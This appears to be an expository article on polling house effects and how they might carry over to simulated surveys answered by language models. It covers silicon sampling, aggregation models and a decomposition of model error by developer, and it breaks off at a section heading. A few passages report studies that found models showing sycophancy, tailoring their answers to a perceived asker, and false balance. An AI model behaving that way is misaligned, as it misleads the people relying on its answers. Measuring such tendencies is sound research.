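# Vendor House Effects in Language-Model Simulations of Human Opinion and Behavior

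## Simulated survey respondents and the idea of a house effect

A house effect is a polling firm's consistent tendency to report higher or lower results than other firms, or than the truth, on the same quantity. If one firm's polls put a president's approval about three points higher than other firms' polls do, month after month, those three points are its house effect. The term comes from surveys of people, but since 2022 researchers and companies have also run surveys in which a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, answers in place of people. In this method, called silicon sampling, the model answers under assigned descriptions of people, and its answers are treated as a survey sample. Companies train their models differently, so the results may be consistently higher or lower depending on whose model is used.

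### How a poll works, and why pollsters disagree

A poll estimates what a population thinks by questioning a small part of it. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center invited 5,854 members of a panel of randomly selected adults to take a survey in February 2026, and 5,119 did. It put the margin of sampling error at plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. This margin accounts for chance in who was selected, since a different random sample of 5,119 people would have given slightly different percentages. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many interviews.

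Pollsters weight the raw answers because the people who take surveys rarely match the country's population. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, the pollster gives each of them a weight of two. The percentage that appears in the news is the weighted one. Weighting can only partly correct for the absence of people who never took part. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3 percent.

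All of this takes judgment, and competent firms make different choices. The poll-averaging website 50+1 (2026) lists sampling, fieldwork, weighting, mode (such as phone or web), screening and question wording among the choices that can skew results. Election pollsters must also predict who will vote, because people are bad at predicting whether they will, as Dimock (2026) points out in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*. Some firms also recruit from opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves, and then correct the sample with modeling that outsiders often cannot inspect.

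A firm tends to keep its choices from one poll to the next, so its errors repeat. More interviews do not correct these errors. If a firm's turnout model favors Republicans by two points, it will still do so with ten times the sample.

### Silicon sampling, step by step

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the interview with a model because response rates have fallen for decades and the cost of each completed interview keeps rising. The procedure copies the poll's steps.

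A simulated survey begins with personas, descriptions of people (age, party, biography) that the researcher places in the prompt, the text the model receives. According to *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), a popular method is to use the demographic and political traits of a real person. The alternative is to draw combinations of traits from a statistical picture of the population. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, did this for *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a test on 14 Senate races. Its researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million cells, each giving an estimate of how many people share one combination of traits. They had adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's figures for party identification.

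Each persona then goes into a prompt with a survey question. A short one might read:

> You are a 46-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, earn about $55,000 a year, go to church most weeks and lean Republican. Do you favor or oppose requiring employers to offer paid maternity leave? Reply with one word: Favor or Oppose.

One run of the model on such a prompt is a simulated respondent. The answer is partly random because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and then draws from the likely ones. The woman from Ohio may favor paid leave on one run and oppose it on the next. Researchers can record the drawn answer, or skip the draw and record the probability, as Verasight did for voting intentions from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. They repeat the process for every persona, weight the answers where the mix of personas does not match the population, and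 add them up.

The output of a simulated survey looks just like a poll's, but a larger sample doesn't necessarily provide more information about the public. A researcher can generate 500 simulated respondents or 50,000, but as 50+1 notes, the extra ones are only more draws from the same model. They bring the result closer to the model's long-run average. Whether that average matches public opinion depends on the model.

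A persona with half a dozen traits describes a type of person, and thousands of real people may fit it. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. Ku and colleagues built digital twins from a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters. Each prompt held a participant's demographic profile, their verbatim answers to 28 questions, and figures on how the whole population had responded. The model had to supply the same person's answers to 14 other questions. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), which draws on an interview with Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, places the digital twin at one end of a spectrum and a chatbot that makes up a voter on request at the other. Between them is the synthetic population, which reproduces the distribution of traits in a public without copying any individual.

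### Where the practice came from

The name and much of the method come from *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that the model contained many slants, rather than the single pervasive one assumed in most discussion of bias in language models, and that describing a particular kind of person in the prompt would bring out the corresponding slant. Their prompts were short autobiographies for the model to continue: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican."

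Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background within a model mirror those within human subgroups. They proposed four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. A reader should be able to infer the persona from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the persona, in form as well as content. Taken together, the answers should show the same correlations as human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, preferring repeated support across many datasets and groups.

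One line of probability shows why they needed personas. Let V be a vote for the Republican and B a backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backstories. In words: take the chance that a person with a given backstory votes Republican, multiply it by how common that backstory is, and add up the results. GPT-3 learned from internet text, and internet users are not a cross-section of voters, so the model's own P(B) is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backstories of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. The other factor, P(V | B), they had to take from the model. This is where a developer's lean would enter. A researcher who reruns the survey on another company's model keeps the same P(B) and gets a new P(V | B), and getting the mix of personas right does nothing to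 correct it.

For the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, they gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each ANES participant, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name as the completion of "In 2016, I voted for", with the year changed to match the election. The Republican shares of the two-party vote were as follows.

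| Election | ANES participants | GPT-3 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | +6.0 |

The simulated vote matched the vote each person reported in 85 to 89 percent of cases. Agreement was much lower for independents who leaned to neither party, at 53 percent in 2020, barely above chance. In a separate study, Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people judge short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists.

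The paper described the errors in the table as mild, which seems fair for an early attempt. But the errors also change direction, and a house effect has to be consistent. GPT-3's estimates were too low for the Republican candidate twice and then too high, so even a single model answering nearly the same question did not show a steady partisan lean. Three elections are too few to settle anything, and the last took place after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

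GPT-3's accuracy in the table also depends on the human benchmark, which is the real survey result, election result or experiment against which researchers score a simulation. Here the benchmark was the ANES participants' own reports. Donald Trump won about 47.7 percent of the two-party vote in 2020, so GPT-3 would look nearly perfect for that year if it were scored against the election result. That comparison would overstate its accuracy, because the personas came from ANES participants and the model was meant to answer as they had.

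Another line of work, which began at about the same time, simulated experiments instead of polls. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) ran simulated participants through versions of classic human-subject studies, varying little more than each participant's surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). Larger models generally gave more faithful replications.

### Simulated polls as a product

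Two kinds of company are involved in a commercial simulated poll. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek, trains the model. The simulation firm sells synthetic survey results built on one or more developers' models, usually adding its own data and prompts. The distinction matters when looking for a lean in the results, because two simulation firms that use the same developer's model may share its errors, and a single firm's results may shift when it changes developer.

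The best-known simulation firm is Aaru, which New Statesman (2026) describes as a billion-dollar New York start-up. Another, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026, and in March the survey-software company Qualtrics announced that clients could combine human and synthetic panels on one platform, according to 50+1. Political scientists have also taken up the method. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated respondents could mimic human ones in polling for the 2026 midterms. By contrast, Deane (2026) wrote in September, in *How Pew Research Center is*, that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Two days later Pew published its own test of digital twins, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026), which concluded "Not Really."

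Most people who heard of simulated survey respondents in 2026 probably did so through a story about maternal health. On March 19, Axios ran an interview with Olivia Walton, the founder of a maternal-health center at the nonprofit Heartland Forward. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited new findings by Aaru that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses." Aaru had simulated the responses rather than surveying people. Axios later updated the story to identify Aaru as an AI simulation research firm and added an editor's note about the change. *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, a New York Times guest essay by Weatherby and Recht, called the findings "made up." 50+1 announced that it would exclude simulated results from its averages.

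A reporter could easily miss that the respondents in Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) were simulated, because it has the format and vocabulary of an ordinary poll release and discloses the method only in a note at the end. Its first finding is that 88 percent of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem. Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated that figure at the end of the month and attributed it to the nonprofit. Nearly 60 percent of "respondents" report that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, although simulated respondents have no pregnancies or relatives to report on. The note says that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data" and claims that this approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias.

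The headline depends heavily on that last assertion because the reported majority was thin. The simulation put trust in physicians at 52.6 percent and trust in nurses at 52.1 percent. A three-point lean in the underlying model would be enough to create or erase that majority. The note does not name the language model.

### The question

Suppose two teams run that questionnaire with the same personas, prompts and weights, one on OpenAI's model and the other on Google's. Do their results differ consistently, with the same developer's model showing higher trust in doctors again next month and scoring higher on related questions? Could a reader tell from the published percentages alone? Readers of election polls have some protection because they can compare many firms' polls of the same race and eventually check them against the result. A simulated poll about trust in nurses may have neither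 a competing poll nor human data to check it against.

A lean measured against a benchmark can have several sources. In Verasight's Senate test, the simulated forecasts ran 5.7 points too Republican on average against preliminary returns, while averages of real polls from the same date ran 3.8 points too Republican. GPT-6-sol, the personas, the prompt, and whatever skewed the real polls may each have contributed to the 5.7-point error. A single run on one model cannot separate these contributions. Estimating the model's share requires repeated runs that give the same questions and personas to another developer's model.

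## How polling house effects are defined and estimated

In the 1970s the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which runs the General Social Survey (GSS), and the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates regularly asked Americans how much confidence they had in major institutions, and their results often disagreed. Tom W. Smith of NORC examined the discrepancies in *Can We Have Confidence in Confidence?* and took up the wider problem of differences between survey organizations in *In Search of House Effects* (1978). If one firm finds 40 percent support for something in 1973 and another finds 35 percent in 1975, the public may have changed its mind, or the second firm may just get lower numbers, and a trend line through both surveys would look the same either way.

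### Asking the same question twice

To hold the wording and the date fixed, Smith searched the archives for cases in which two organizations had independently asked an identical question at about the same time, and found 38 from the 1970s. In each, the GSS had borrowed the question from Gallup, Roper or the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, and the original organization had kept asking it. In 33 of these cases the two surveys were no more than five months apart, and in ten of those 33 the results differed by more than chance would explain.

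Some of the ten had nothing to do with the firms. Support for more environmental spending was 13 points lower in a Roper survey of December 1973 than in the GSS the following March, but the oil embargo dominated the news that December. Michigan's respondents were more likely than the GSS's to recall voting for Richard Nixon in 1968, but Michigan's question named Nixon first, while the GSS's named Hubert Humphrey first. The clearest difference between houses was in "don't know" answers, which Roper recorded more often than the GSS on every question about national spending. Smith concluded that house effects were real but not "a large and systemic problem."

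In a planned test in 1980, NORC and Michigan put identical questions on that year's GSS and American National Election Study, part of the series from which Argyle and colleagues later took their personas. Smith found significant differences on 16 of 17 questions (*House Effects*, 1981; journal version, *House effects and the reproducibility of survey measurements*, 1982). "Don't know" answers were again the main cause. Michigan recorded more of them on every question, apparently because its interviewers encouraged people to admit that they had no opinion. With these answers removed, ten differences remained significant, though they were smaller, and Smith thought real changes in opinion between the surveys probably explained many of them.

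The two surveys still ranked eleven spending priorities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.955, and the correlations between people's opinions and their sex, race or region were nearly identical. A house effect can therefore change many of the percentages in a survey while leaving comparisons between issues and between groups mostly unchanged.

### Where a firm's lean comes from

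One source of house effects is the sampling frame, the list or pool from which a firm draws its respondents. A telephone poll will miss people without telephones however many calls the firm makes. The mode of interview is another source, although its effect is hard to isolate. In the Australian polls that Simon Jackman (2005) analyzed in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, an internet poll had the largest house effect, followed by a mostly face-to-face poll and then the telephone polls. But the internet respondents were also self-selected, so that poll's large effect may have come from the sampling. Question wording and order matter too, as the Nixon example shows.

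Election pollsters also have to handle "don't know" answers. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, describe two common ways of allocating undecided voters: in proportion to the candidates' existing support, or equally. Suppose 50 percent of respondents favor one candidate, 30 percent favor the other and 20 percent are undecided. The proportional rule gives the leader 62.5 percent and the equal rule gives 60, so two firms with identical interviews but different rules would publish figures for the leader's share that are 2.5 points apart. The choice matters more when more voters are undecided. About 5.1 percent of American voters were undecided in the week before the 2016 presidential election, compared with 2.7 to 3.9 percent before the previous three.

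Weighting can add a lean or fail to remove one. According to a review cited by Bon and colleagues, the 2016 polls erred partly because their samples contained too many college graduates and pollsters did not adequately adjust for this. Likely-voter rules are another source of lean, since a firm that counts only people who voted last time will miss a surge of new voters.

A firm's lean can also change when its procedures do. To account for this, *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) gives the firm Reid Research a second effect that depends on the method it was using. The estimate for one party, New Zealand First, still did not change, and Reid Research continued to understate that party's vote by about 1.5 points.

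### The standard model

Smith could compare two surveys only when they had asked the same question at nearly the same time. During an election campaign, firms poll on different days while opinion may be changing, and Jackman built his model for that situation. He applied it to the 2004 Australian federal election, for which five firms published 66 polls between mid-June and October 9. They measured the two-party-preferred vote, which counts each ballot for whichever of the two main sides it ranks higher. The governing Coalition's share ranged from 42 to 54 percent across the polls, a wider range than its election results had covered in 22 elections since 1949. Differences between firms accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the polls.

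The model treats each published figure as a sum of three parts:

poll result = opinion on that day + firm effect + sampling noise

or, in symbols,

yᵢ = α(t) + δ(j) + εᵢ

where i is the poll, t the day and j the firm.

The noise, εᵢ, is the sampling error, which differs from poll to poll. In a poll of 1,000 people with a candidate near 50 percent, its standard deviation is about 1.6 points.

The firm effect, δ(j), is the same for every poll a firm conducts, so averaging the firm's polls reduces the noise but not the firm effect.

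Opinion, α(t), is what everyone wants to know and nobody observes. Jackman assumed that it follows a random walk:

α(t) = α(t−1) + a small random change

The best guess for today's support is yesterday's support. He limited the standard deviation of the daily change to at most one percentage point. This random walk makes polls from different days comparable. Suppose one firm polled only in July, when the Coalition was doing badly, and another only in September, after it had recovered. Comparing their averages would show a house effect even if neither firm had one. The random walk uses other firms' polls to estimate how far opinion moved between July and September, and attributes only the remaining difference to the firms.

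A firm with one or two polls poses a problem, because its firm effect is hard to distinguish from luck. The usual remedy is partial pooling, which pulls each firm's estimate toward the average of all firms, and pulls hardest where there is least data. If opinion were known, the estimate would be

estimated firm effect = observed gap × v² / (v² + s²/n)

Here v is the typical spread of true effects across firms, s is the noise in a single poll, and n is the firm's number of polls. If v and s are both 2 points, a firm whose only poll is 4 points high gets an estimated effect of 2 points, while a firm whose 16 polls average 4 points high gets about 3.8.

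*The Economist*'s election model uses partial pooling, as Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026) describe in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*. It draws all firm effects from a single bell curve centered on zero. It also has separate effects for the mode of interview and the population polled (such as likely or registered voters), so data from other online polls help the model adjust a new online pollster's first result. Jackman, who had only five firms, used a curve so wide that it barely pulled his estimates toward its center.

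### Why the firm effects need a fixed point

As written, the model has no unique solution. Raising opinion by two points on every day and lowering every firm effect by two points leaves their sums unchanged, so the polls fit both versions equally well, no matter how many polls there are. Jackman wrote that "the model unravels" without something to pin down the level of support.

Suppose three firms report that a candidate has 46, 48 and 53 percent on the eve of an election, with samples so large that noise is negligible. One way to estimate the firms' house effects is to require them to sum to zero. Estimated opinion is then the mean of the three polls, 49 percent, and the effects are −3, −1 and +4. These are relative house effects, which measure each firm against the average of the three. If the candidate then wins 51 percent, the absolute house effects, which measure each firm against the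 actual result, are −5, −3 and +2.

| Firm | Reported | Relative effect (mean = 49) | Error (result = 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | −3 | −5 |
| B | 48 | −1 | −3 |
| C | 53 | +4 | +2 |
| Average | 49 | 0 | −2 |

Each error in the last column is the firm's relative effect plus a shared error of −2. No one could have known the shared error before the votes came in, because the same reports of 46, 48 and 53 would have been consistent with a result of 45 or 55. Firm C, which looked like the outlier, was the most accurate of the three.

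The same thing happened in Australia. Jackman used the election as an anchor, fixing opinion on October 9 at the Coalition's actual share, 52.74 percent, and working backward from there. The fourth column below gives his estimates, in percentage points. The last column subtracts their average, −2.9, to show roughly what a sum-to-zero rule would have produced.

| Firm | Interviews | 95% interval | Error against election | Relative effect |
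|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Phone | −2.0 to +1.8 | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | Phone | −2.8 to +0.6 | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | Phone | −4.6 to −1.2 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −6.6 to −3.2 | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet | −7.3 to −4.2 | −5.7 | −2.8 |

Without the election result, Newspoll would have appeared to have no bias, and Galaxy, which was almost exactly right, would have looked like the most biased firm in the country. Jackman had assumed in a pre-election version of the paper that the polls were right on average, but the result did not support that assumption.

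His estimates also depended on what the firms were measuring. Newspoll understated the Coalition's two-party vote by 2.9 points but its first preferences, the share of voters who ranked it first, by only 1.4. ACNielsen's error was −1.1 on the two-party vote and +1.1 on first preferences. The firms differed in how they allocated the second preferences of minor-party supporters. A house effect is therefore specific to both the firm and the quantity measured, and an estimate for one quantity may not apply to another, even when both come from the same interviews.

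### How much error the firms share

The best-known estimate of how large shared polling errors usually are comes from *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018), which compared 4,221 American polls with the results of the 608 state-level elections they covered. All the polls were from the last three weeks of campaigns between 1998 and 2014, which left little time for voters to change their minds.

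The polls' root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the published margins of error implied. A 95 percent margin should contain the result 95 times in 100, but margins based on simple random sampling contained it for 88 percent of presidential polls, 74 percent of polls for governor and 73 percent of Senate polls.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues then split the error in two. For each election, their model has one bias shared by all the polls, which may drift over the three weeks, and an allowance for extra scatter among the polls. Ignoring its direction, the shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.2 in presidential races, compared with typical total errors of 3.7, 3.9 and 2.5 points. The squares of the two parts add up to the squared total error, so the shared bias made up very roughly a third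 of the squared error in Senate and governor's races and a quarter in presidential ones.

The model has no term for individual firms' house effects, so it counts them as variance, and a firm that leans two points Republican adds to the scatter. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the line between bias and variance partly a matter of choice. The choice is convenient here because it leaves the shared bias as close as possible to the −2 in the three-firm example.

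Competing firms may miss in the same direction because they have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so an unexpected turnout affects all their polls. Supporters of a trailing candidate may also be less likely to respond, and most firms do not correct for this. When polls in a state were too favorable to one party's candidate for Senate, they tended to be too favorable to its candidates for governor and president as well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50.

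These estimates may be somewhat high. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, replaced the straight-line drift with a random walk like Jackman's, so that a late change in voters' preferences would not count as polling error. They concluded that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by 10 percent for presidential elections and 25 percent for Senate elections. They still found considerable shared error after this correction, with presidential polls overstating Democratic support by about two points in both 2016 and 2020.

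### Adjusting a polling average

Poll aggregators use house effects to make firms' polls comparable before averaging them. Suppose only firm C, of the three firms above, publishes polls one week. A simple average of that week's polls would jump from 49 to 53 percent even though opinion had not changed. Subtracting C's house effect of +4 keeps the average at 49. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) lists FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's *Silver Bulletin* and *The New York Times* among the aggregators that adjust for house effects. The Princeton Election Consortium combined polls without this adjustment.

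The adjustment does not change the shared error. After an aggregator subtracts house effects of −3, −1 and +4, all three firms stand at 49 percent, which is two points too low. Their agreement can do harm if readers mistake it for accuracy. Averaging over more firms does not help either, because a bias common to all the polls remains in the average, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues stress.

An aggregator would prefer to use absolute house effects, but the election result needed to calculate them arrives too late. Branstetter and colleagues consider three alternatives. One is to infer each firm's lean from its methods, but firms often keep these secret. Another is to assume that the polls as a group have no lean, or some chosen lean, which fails whenever the whole industry gets the result wrong. The centered bell curve in *The Economist*'s model is a softer form of that assumption. The third,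 which they chose, is to rely on each firm's record in past elections. This required matching more than 1,500 spellings of pollsters' names to 481 organizations, which was itself difficult.

Firms' past errors help correct their current polls only to the extent that those errors repeat, and errors shared across firms often do not. Across all the elections that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied, the errors centered on zero, with polls too Republican in some races and too Democratic in others. Branstetter and colleagues found that state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 and Democratic in the decade that followed. Their corrections for Florida, based on firms' records as of October of each election year, lagged behind this change. The corrections moved the 2012 polls 2.0 points toward the Democrat. In 2016, when polls across the country overstated the Democrat, they moved Florida's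 polls only 0.04 points toward the Republican. By 2020 the lag had shrunk somewhat, with a correction of 1.3 points toward the Republican.

Forecasters must therefore choose a value for the shared polling error themselves. *The Economist*'s model allows for such an error but sets its expected value to zero, and Han and colleagues note that its size cannot be estimated from one year's polls. They reran the model as of two weeks before the 2016 election, assuming that polls were about one point too favorable to one side. This shifted the forecast by a substantial number of electoral votes. A forecast of an 80 percent chance of victory thus depends heavily on an assumption that forecasters cannot check against the polls themselves.

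If a shared error stays constant through a campaign, it cancels when one month's polls are subtracted from the next month's, so the trend can be right even when the level is wrong. Checking the level requires outside information, which election results provide every few years for one kind of question. Smith could show that Michigan recorded more "don't knows" than NORC, but he had no official count of how many Americans really had no opinion about welfare spending. For most opinion questions, then, comparing organizations yields only relative house effects, and the same will be true of comparing language models unless someone also surveys people.

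## What a house effect would be in a language model

A polling firm's lean comes from how it finds and questions people, but all firms poll the same public. In a simulated survey, even the answers come from a model that one company trained. The parts of a poll correspond roughly to the parts of a simulation as follows.

| Part of a poll | Counterpart in a simulation | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
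| Sampling frame and recruitment | Set of personas | Simulation firm or researcher |
| Question wording and order | Prompt | Simulation firm or researcher |
| Weighting and turnout rules | Weighting and turnout rules | Simulation firm or researcher |
| Respondents' answers | Model's answers | Developer |
| Chance in who ends up in the sample | Chance in which words the model draws | Nobody, but more runs reduce it |

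A model developer is more like a company that recruits an online panel and rents it to several polling firms than like a polling firm such as Gallup. Polls that use the same panel tend to share its lean.

The analogy is also weaker because a simulation only predicts what a poll would find. It "produces no new data," according to *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article in Nate Silver's newsletter. A poll with a house effect still contains new information about the public, so subtracting the house effect leaves a measurement. Subtracting a developer's relative lean from a simulation leaves a prediction that agrees with the average of the models compared.

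### Who the house is

The house could be the developer, one of its models, one dated version of that model, or the simulation firm that sells the results. For a client of a simulation firm, the firm is the natural choice. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that Electric Twin averages several predictions for each simulated respondent, using different models and prompts, and that Aaru gives its agents news that the people they represent would be likely to read. If several simulation firms regularly published results on the same questions, Jackman's model could estimate their house effects as it did for Australian pollsters. But each estimate would reflect a firm's whole method, so it would not show how much of the lean came from the developer's model.

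A developer can also influence the results twice, through the model that writes the personas and the model that answers for them. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), models did both. As they added more detail to the personas, the simulated electorate moved left, until every state voted Democratic. The bias remained when the researchers ran each model's personas through all the other models. Replacing only the model that answers therefore keeps any lean already written into the personas.

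A difference between developers' models can have several causes. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) lists training text, model architecture, later training and system settings among the ways developers' models differ, and points out that comparing developers cannot separate the effects of these factors.

Models from the same developer do not necessarily behave alike. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked simulated shoppers about sneakers and boots, using ten models from two families, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model favored sneakers and Qwen's favored boots, but the estimated preference also rose and fell irregularly with model size within each family. Comparing one model from each family therefore cannot show whether the families differ or only those two models do.

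The version matters because developers update models without notice, as Kishore (2026) warns in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*. A lean measured in March may belong to a model that customers can no longer use in June.

### Default opinions and errors in role

A model will usually answer a survey question even without a persona. These answers are its default opinions, and they can differ greatly from the errors it makes when it answers as someone else.

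Suppose a model favors mandatory paid leave in 90 percent of runs without a persona and 45 percent of runs with Republican personas. A survey of real Republicans also finds 45 percent in favor. This model has a strong default opinion, but its answers as a Republican match the survey. Another model splits evenly by default but answers "favor" for 60 percent of the same personas, which is 15 points too high. Only the error with personas affects a simulated survey, so a test of a chatbot's politics may reveal little about how well it simulates respondents.

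Some researchers now measure the two separately. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses a default condition, where the prompt asks for "the perspective you would normally take", and a steered condition, where the prompt supplies a principle to apply. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) scores a model's own answers separately from its estimates of how a particular group would answer.

A default opinion also depends on the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models 30 highly partisan questions, adding a sentence about who was asking. When the asker was a student doing civics homework, the answers were about the same as with no introduction. When the asker was a retiree or "an ordinary American," the answers moved slightly away from those of real Democrats. Partisan cues changed the answers much more.

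The errors models make when playing a persona can differ by persona as well as by model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared three models' predictions with the answers of 340 people. Every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. On vaccine safety, each step toward the Republican end of a seven-point party scale added 0.05 to the expected error of GPT-5.4-mini, 0.12 to that of Gemini 3 Flash and 0.19 to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose predictions were also the most skewed toward skepticism.

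A model's errors about different demographic groups may cancel in the national figure. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Aaron Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. If a model puts support for a policy six points too high among Democrats and six points too low among Republicans, its total will be right for a population split evenly between them. In a state that is 60 percent Republican and 40 percent Democratic, the same model's total will be 1.2 points too low. A model's house effect therefore depends on the mix of personas it simulates.

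### Splitting the error into parts

To define the effect, take the percentage from a simulated survey, subtract the human benchmark, and divide the difference into parts:

simulated result − human result = shared error + developer effect + model effect + developer-by-question effect + prompt effect + repeat noise

or, in symbols,

e = μ + δ(d) + γ(m) + θ(d,q) + π(p) + ε

where d is the developer, m the model, q the question and p the wording of the prompt. As in Jackman's model, the effects need a fixed point, so the developer effects sum to zero across developers, and the model effects sum to zero within each developer.

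The shared error, μ, is the average error of all the developers' models. It includes any mistake in the benchmark, because if the human survey is two points too low, every model will look two points too high. The shared error may also differ from question to question.

The candidate for a house effect is the developer effect, δ(d), which is how far a developer's models depart, on average, from the shared error.

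The model effect, γ(m), is how far one model departs from the average for its developer.

The developer-by-question effect, θ(d,q), is the part of a developer's lean that changes with the question. If a developer's models run four points high on abortion and four points low on taxes, the errors cancel and the developer has no house effect across the two questions, although both results are wrong. This part can be large. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared scores that several providers' models gave the same texts. In one decomposition, consistent differences between providers accounted for 33.4 percent of the variance, and differences that changed from text to text accounted for 32.2 percent.

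The prompt effect, π(p), comes from the choice among wordings that mean the same thing. Its size depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas but only 4 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. If every model gets the same wordings, the effect of a wording that raises all their answers equally cancels out when researchers compare developers. A full analysis needs an extra term for any wording that raises only one developer's answers, because that effect remains in the comparison.

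Repeat noise, ε, is what changes when the same model gets the same prompt again.

### An example with four models

Suppose developer A has two models whose errors on a question are +6 and +4 points, and developer B has two whose errors are +1 and −1. Each figure averages over enough personas, wordings and runs to make noise negligible.

The shared error is the average of the four errors, +2.5. A's models average +5, which is 2.5 above the shared error, and B's average zero, which is 2.5 below it. The rest of each model's error is its distance from its developer's average.

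| Model | Error | Shared error | Developer effect | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +6 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1 |
| A2 | +4 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −1 |
| B1 | +1 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +1 |
| B2 | −1 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

B's models are right on average but have a developer effect of −2.5. The Australian firm Galaxy was also accurate, even though its estimates were far from its competitors'.

The effects also depend on which developers are compared. Adding a developer C whose models err by +10 and +8 raises the shared error to about +4.7 and lowers A's developer effect from +2.5 to +0.3, although A's models have not changed.

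Results from one question cannot show whether a lean is general or specific to that question. Suppose the positions reverse on another question, with A's models averaging zero and B's averaging +5. Averaged over both questions, the developers tie, so the five-point gap on each question is entirely a developer-by-question effect.

### When "developer house effect" is the right name

The term "house effect" fits only if the developer effect is large compared with the model and developer-by-question effects. In the example, the developer effect is 2.5 points and the model effect is 1 point. If A's models had erred by +11 and −1 instead, their average error would still be +5, but knowing a model came from A would hardly help predict its error.

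The lean must also persist when the developer releases new versions. To test this, researchers could estimate each developer's lean from last year's models, subtract it from this year's results, and see whether the errors shrink. If they don't, the lean was specific to particular models.

Bosnjakovic ran the closest existing test of a developer effect, giving 18 models from six developers multiple-choice scenarios about traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to defer to or flatter the user. The spread between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the spread among models from the same developer. These ratios overstate the developer effect because, with about three models per developer, chance alone would make the averages differ by roughly 0.58 times the within-developer spread.

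A developer's average can also hide differences between its models. Meta had the worst average of any developer on false balance, which means treating unequal evidence as equal, but its Llama 3.3 70B scored better than every Anthropic model. Much of Meta's poor average came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Bosnjakovic found that developers ranked in a fairly consistent order on 14 scales that measure failures such as sycophancy. Three other scales measured evaluative lean, such as views of economic inequality, which is closer to what opinion polls measure. The order was not consistent across those three, but so few scales give little chance of detecting a pattern. The study used neither personas nor a human benchmark, so it measured the models' default behavior and not their errors when simulating people.

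The percentage of variance that an effect explains is a poor guide to its size. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered a questionnaire about ADHD symptoms while playing personas with low, moderate or high symptom levels. Model choice explained only 0.30 percent of the variance in these self-reports, yet the average score for moderate personas ranged from 15.7 with Claude to 22.1 with GPT OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The percentage was tiny because scores differed so much between personas, from below 2 to above 30. A six-point gap would matter to someone estimating how common a symptom is, so researchers should report house effects in the units of the survey.

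### A study that could estimate it

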